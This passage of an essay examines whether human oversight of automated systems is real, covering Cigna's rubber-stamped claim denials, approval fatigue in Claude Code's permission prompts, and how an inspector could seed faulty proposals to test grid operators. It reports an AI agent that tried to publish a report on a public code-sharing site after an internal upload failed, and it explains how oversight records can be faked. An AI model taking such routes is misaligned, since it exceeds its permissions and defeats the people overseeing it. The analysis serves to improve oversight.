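These doctors were present, responded promptly and had the authority to decide, but they lacked the patient's record and the time to read it. Cigna sent them monthly scorecards showing how many such claims they had handled.

Money may explain the arrangement. Former executives said that processing a refusal the ordinary way could cost a few hundred dollars. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to refuse about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. If those figures are right, properly reviewing each claim would have cost more than refusing it saved.

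Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. In a fuller reply, Cigna (2023) said that the process used simple code-matching software, not artificial intelligence, and covered about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It said that the review took place after treatment and so denied nobody care, that most patients paid nothing extra when a claim was refused, and that such refusals made up less than 1 percent of all claims. InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims* reports that the company told a court that the lawsuits following the article rested on a "fundamental misunderstanding" of the process.

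Most of these points concern how much harm the process did. Many of the refusals may also have been correct under Cigna's policies, since software is good at matching codes. But a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim can't be checking the software's medical conclusion, so the doctor's signature adds no evidence that the conclusion is right.

### Approving 97 percent of prompts

Coding agents, which are AI systems that write software and run commands on a user's computer, put ordinary users in a similar position. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The newsletter Resilient Cyber cited a company figure that users approved 93 percent of prompts. By August 2026 the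 approval rate was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The two figures may cover different users and commands, so the increase isn't proof that people became less careful.

Many users stopped the prompts from appearing. By June 2026, 48 percent of command-line users had written standing rules that allowed practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether. The software's designers had built in these options, just as the designers of ships' watch alarms had included a switch that let crews leave them off.

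An approval rate of 97 percent could still be reasonable if nearly all the commands were safe, so Anthropic ran a seeded test with 1,053 paid testers. Once in each session, it replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This resembles the decline that Mackworth found in people watching a dial, although testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been hastier than the rest.

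The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful. Anthropic was also testing the case for a change to its own product. Still, these biases would have to be very large for a result of 13.6 percent to be consistent with effective oversight.

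Anthropic's response was to replace most prompts with an automated check, which in August 2026 became the default for new sessions on several of its plans. In the same test the check blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89 percent. Keeping the testers as a backstop would have added very little:

- commands that the automated check missed: 1,053 − 937 = 116
- of those, commands that the testers refused: 6, or about 5 percent
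- commands blocked by either: 943, or 89.6 percent

Anthropic acknowledges that the check does not eliminate risk and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Like positive train control, the check supervises the action instead of the operator. This may make the system safer, but the person makes fewer of the decisions.

### Do oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requirements for human oversight can do harm. Green surveyed 41 such policies and found that they assumed people could oversee algorithms, although the evidence suggested that people could not do so as the policies expected. Putting a person beside a flawed algorithm can make it look acceptable, give the public a false sense of security, and let the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility when something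 goes wrong. Green proposed that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that their form of oversight works. The public would review that case before the agency could go ahead.

Both earlier cases give this argument some support. Uber limited its software's emergency braking partly because an operator was there to intervene. The NTSB then named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash and the company's failings as contributing factors. At Cigna, the output of code-matching software became a medical decision when a doctor signed it.

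But abolishing the requirement would not have improved either system, and it would have removed a standard for judging them. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would find it hard to comply with state law. The regulator could say this only because the law required an objective and flexible review. Green's proposal keeps a standard for judging systems, because it requires proof that oversight works instead of abandoning oversight.

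There is also evidence that people can oversee automated decisions when the task suits them. A Cigna patient, himself a doctor, appealed the company's refusal to pay for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, but an outside doctor read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. The outside doctor had the file, enough time and no employer with an interest in the result. A single case can't show how often such reviews succeed. Cigna also expected only about 5 percent of patients to appeal.

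Claude Code's users rejected 39 percent of the agent's plans for a whole piece of work, compared with 3 percent of its prompts for permission to run a single command. Many of them may have rejected a plan because they wanted something else, so the 39 percent isn't a detection rate, but it does show that they weren't approving everything by reflex. Together with the airport screeners' results, these cases suggest that oversight works best when people can understand the decision, have the relevant information in front of them, and have a real possibility of saying no.

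Adding a second reviewer helps less than it might seem. If two people each miss 86.4 percent of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, and their errors are independent, about 75 percent will get past both. At the screeners' miss rate of 12 percent, only about 1.4 percent will. A second reviewer therefore helps most when the first already does the job well, and helps less if each relies on the other.

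### What an inspector could check

Suppose a law requires people to stay in control of the software that runs an electricity grid. The software proposes opening and closing circuit breakers, and an operator must approve each proposal. An inspector visits the control room to find out whether the operators are in control. The table applies evidence from vehicles, ships and offices to that inspection. Its entries are inferences, and no one has tested them as a procedure.

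| What must be true | Available evidence | How it could be faked | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Door records, logins, room cameras | A borrowed badge, an open session, old video | Unannounced visits, with the inspector in the room |
| Responsiveness | Times of clicks and replies | Software that clicks | Prompts at random times that the operator answers in front of the inspector |
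| Attention | Gaze data, time with a proposal on screen | Looking without reading | Seeded errors that the operator has to find |
| Understanding | Training certificates, written reasons for decisions | Copied or machine-written reasons | Questions in person about recent decisions, without notes |
| Time | Seconds from proposal to approval | Software that delays each approval | Total workload, compared with the time independent experts need |
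| Authority | A written right to refuse | A policy that managers punish people for using | Past refusals, what happened to those who made them, and private interviews |
| Causal effect | A reject button, logs of rejected actions | A button that changes only the log | A rejection during the visit, checked at the breaker itself |

Of these, time is the easiest to check independently, because an inspector can calculate the maximum average time per decision from the workload, without relying on time records that may have been altered. One Cigna doctor refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Over 40 eight-hour working days, with no breaks or other duties, that would leave an average of at most 9.5 seconds for each claim.

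An inspector may need more than one rejection to test whether the operator's decisions have a causal effect, because an automated system can reach the same result by another route. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The automated check stopped the attempt. In the control room, rejecting a proposal to open one breaker does not protect a district's power supply if the software can then cut it off with another breaker. The inspector should therefore check whether the district still has power as well as whether the first breaker stayed shut.

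Authority is harder to establish because it depends on what operators expect to happen to them if they refuse. A scorecard that counts completed cases can discourage refusals without forbidding them. Operators may not admit this in front of a manager, and even in a private interview they may fear that the manager will find out who said it.

A facility could also satisfy each row with a different person. It might have an expert who understands the software but works only by day, a night operator who clicks to approve, and a manager who is the only one allowed to refuse. Nobody would then be in control, much as tracing fails when one person has the knowledge and another the responsibility. To detect this, the inspector would have to follow individual decisions, including some from the night shift, from the proposal to the breaker, and check that every row of the table holds for the person who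 made each one.

### An operator who approves everything

The inspector finds that one operator approved all 400 proposals in the past month. This could mean that the software is very good or that the operator never reads what it proposes. Suppose, with invented figures, that one proposal in 10,000 is faulty and that an attentive operator rejects 95 percent of the faulty ones and none of the sound ones. The chance of 400 approvals in a row is

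- for an attentive operator: (1 − 0.0001 × 0.95)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 96 percent
- for an operator who approves everything unread: 100 percent

When faulty proposals are rare, an attentive operator is almost as likely to approve all 400 proposals as an inattentive one, so a perfect approval rate barely helps to tell them apart. If one proposal in ten were faulty, the same record would be strong evidence of inattention, because an attentive operator would have almost no chance of approving all 400. But the inspector usually doesn't know how many proposals are faulty. If someone independent could count them reliably, the operator would hardly be necessary.

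A rejection quota would not help. An operator told to reject 3 percent of proposals could reject 12 out of 400 at random and meet the quota without reading any of them.

Seeding creates the missing cases. The inspector mixes ten faulty proposals in with the real ones over several weeks. One might reconnect a line while the records show a repair crew still working on it. The test equipment prevents any of the ten from reaching a breaker, as Anthropic's test prevented the dangerous commands from running. Suppose that an attentive operator rejects each with a probability of 90 percent, while one who hardly reads them rejects 10 percent. If the inspector passes anyone who rejects at least six,

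- an attentive operator fails about once in 600 tests
- an inattentive operator passes about once in 7,000 tests

So the inspector can tell these two operators apart with ten proposals, but needs hundreds to show that an operator's miss rate is very low. The inspector must also check that the operator still approves sound proposals.

This is a practical version of the tracking condition, which concerns what would happen if the facts were different. The approval record can't show that if the facts never varied. The inspector can change one fact, such as the position of the repair crew, leave the rest of the proposal alone, and see whether the decision changes.

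Anthropic's figures are a real example of this. Its users approved 97 percent of ordinary prompts, and its testers approved 86 percent of dangerous ones. The groups and settings differed, but the small gap suggests that people's decisions depended only slightly on what the command would do.

A high score may not show that the operator understands the proposals. In Anthropic's test, the software found more than six times as many dangerous commands as the people did, so an operator who needs to pass has a good reason to let software read the proposals and tell her which to reject. That might make the grid safer, but her score would measure the software's performance. To find out what she understands, the inspector would have to watch her work without that help and ask her to explain what is wrong with a proposal.

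### When the owner wants the check to fail

The comparison with railways fails when the owner does not want a person to have real control. A railway normally wants its driver awake, because it loses trains and pays damages when he falls asleep. A company racing its competitors may see the person in the control room mainly as a source of delay. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that the military advantage of faster reactions may influence how much human judgement armed forces consider acceptable. In such cases the owner may want only the appearance of control, and it also owns the sensors that are supposed to show whether the control is real.

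The contrast isn't absolute. A railway doesn't always enforce its own check; Canadian National knew that its engineers weighted their pedals. Uber had no obvious reason to want a fatal crash, and neglect is enough to explain why it seldom looked at the footage from the camera pointed at its operator. But the effect was much the same as if Uber had wanted the check to fail, because the footage didn't stop her from watching a show.

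Deliberate deception would be harder to deal with than neglect. A second device may catch an accidental failure of the first, but an owner that controls every record can make them all agree. If the door log, the camera and the approval times all pass through the owner's computers, a fourth source on the same computers gives the inspector more data but no independent check. Seals and tamper-resistant recorders don't stop an owner from staging what the sensor records.

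The timing of inspections matters for the same reason. Suppose a facility lets its operators approve proposals unread on 30 percent of days, and an inspector visits on five days chosen at random. The chance that at least one visit falls on such a day is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. If the facility has an hour's warning at the gate and can put its best operator at the desk, the inspector's chance of seeing unread approvals may fall to nearly zero. CN's engineers similarly weighted the pedal only on trips without a supervisor.

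The inspector should therefore rely most on evidence she produces herself or can check outside the facility. She can choose the seeded proposals, decide when they appear and watch the person who answers them. She could make them harder to recognise by altering one detail in real proposals from earlier months. She can also compare the facility's records with readings from meters elsewhere on the grid, which the facility doesn't control. All this is again an inference, and it assumes that the owner lets her insert proposals without warning the operator.

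The law can make some of that access compulsory. For the AI systems it supervises directly, the EU's AI Office can order companies to explain their systems, give access to them and preserve data. It can also inspect premises and bring in independent experts. A company can be fined for supplying misleading information, and refusing an inspection can cost it up to 5 percent of its average daily income or turnover for each day it continues to refuse. These powers make concealment more expensive, but inspectors still have to know what to ask for.

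A state that controls the facility can refuse entry, and it may have genuine secrets to protect. A military commander could reasonably object to a foreign inspector inserting false targets into a weapon system, since the test would reveal how the system chooses targets and might endanger people if it went wrong. The inspector might then have to accept a demonstration on a separate copy, with operators the state had selected. The demonstration could show that those operators could control the copy on the day of the visit, but it would be much weaker evidence about who controls the real system at other times.
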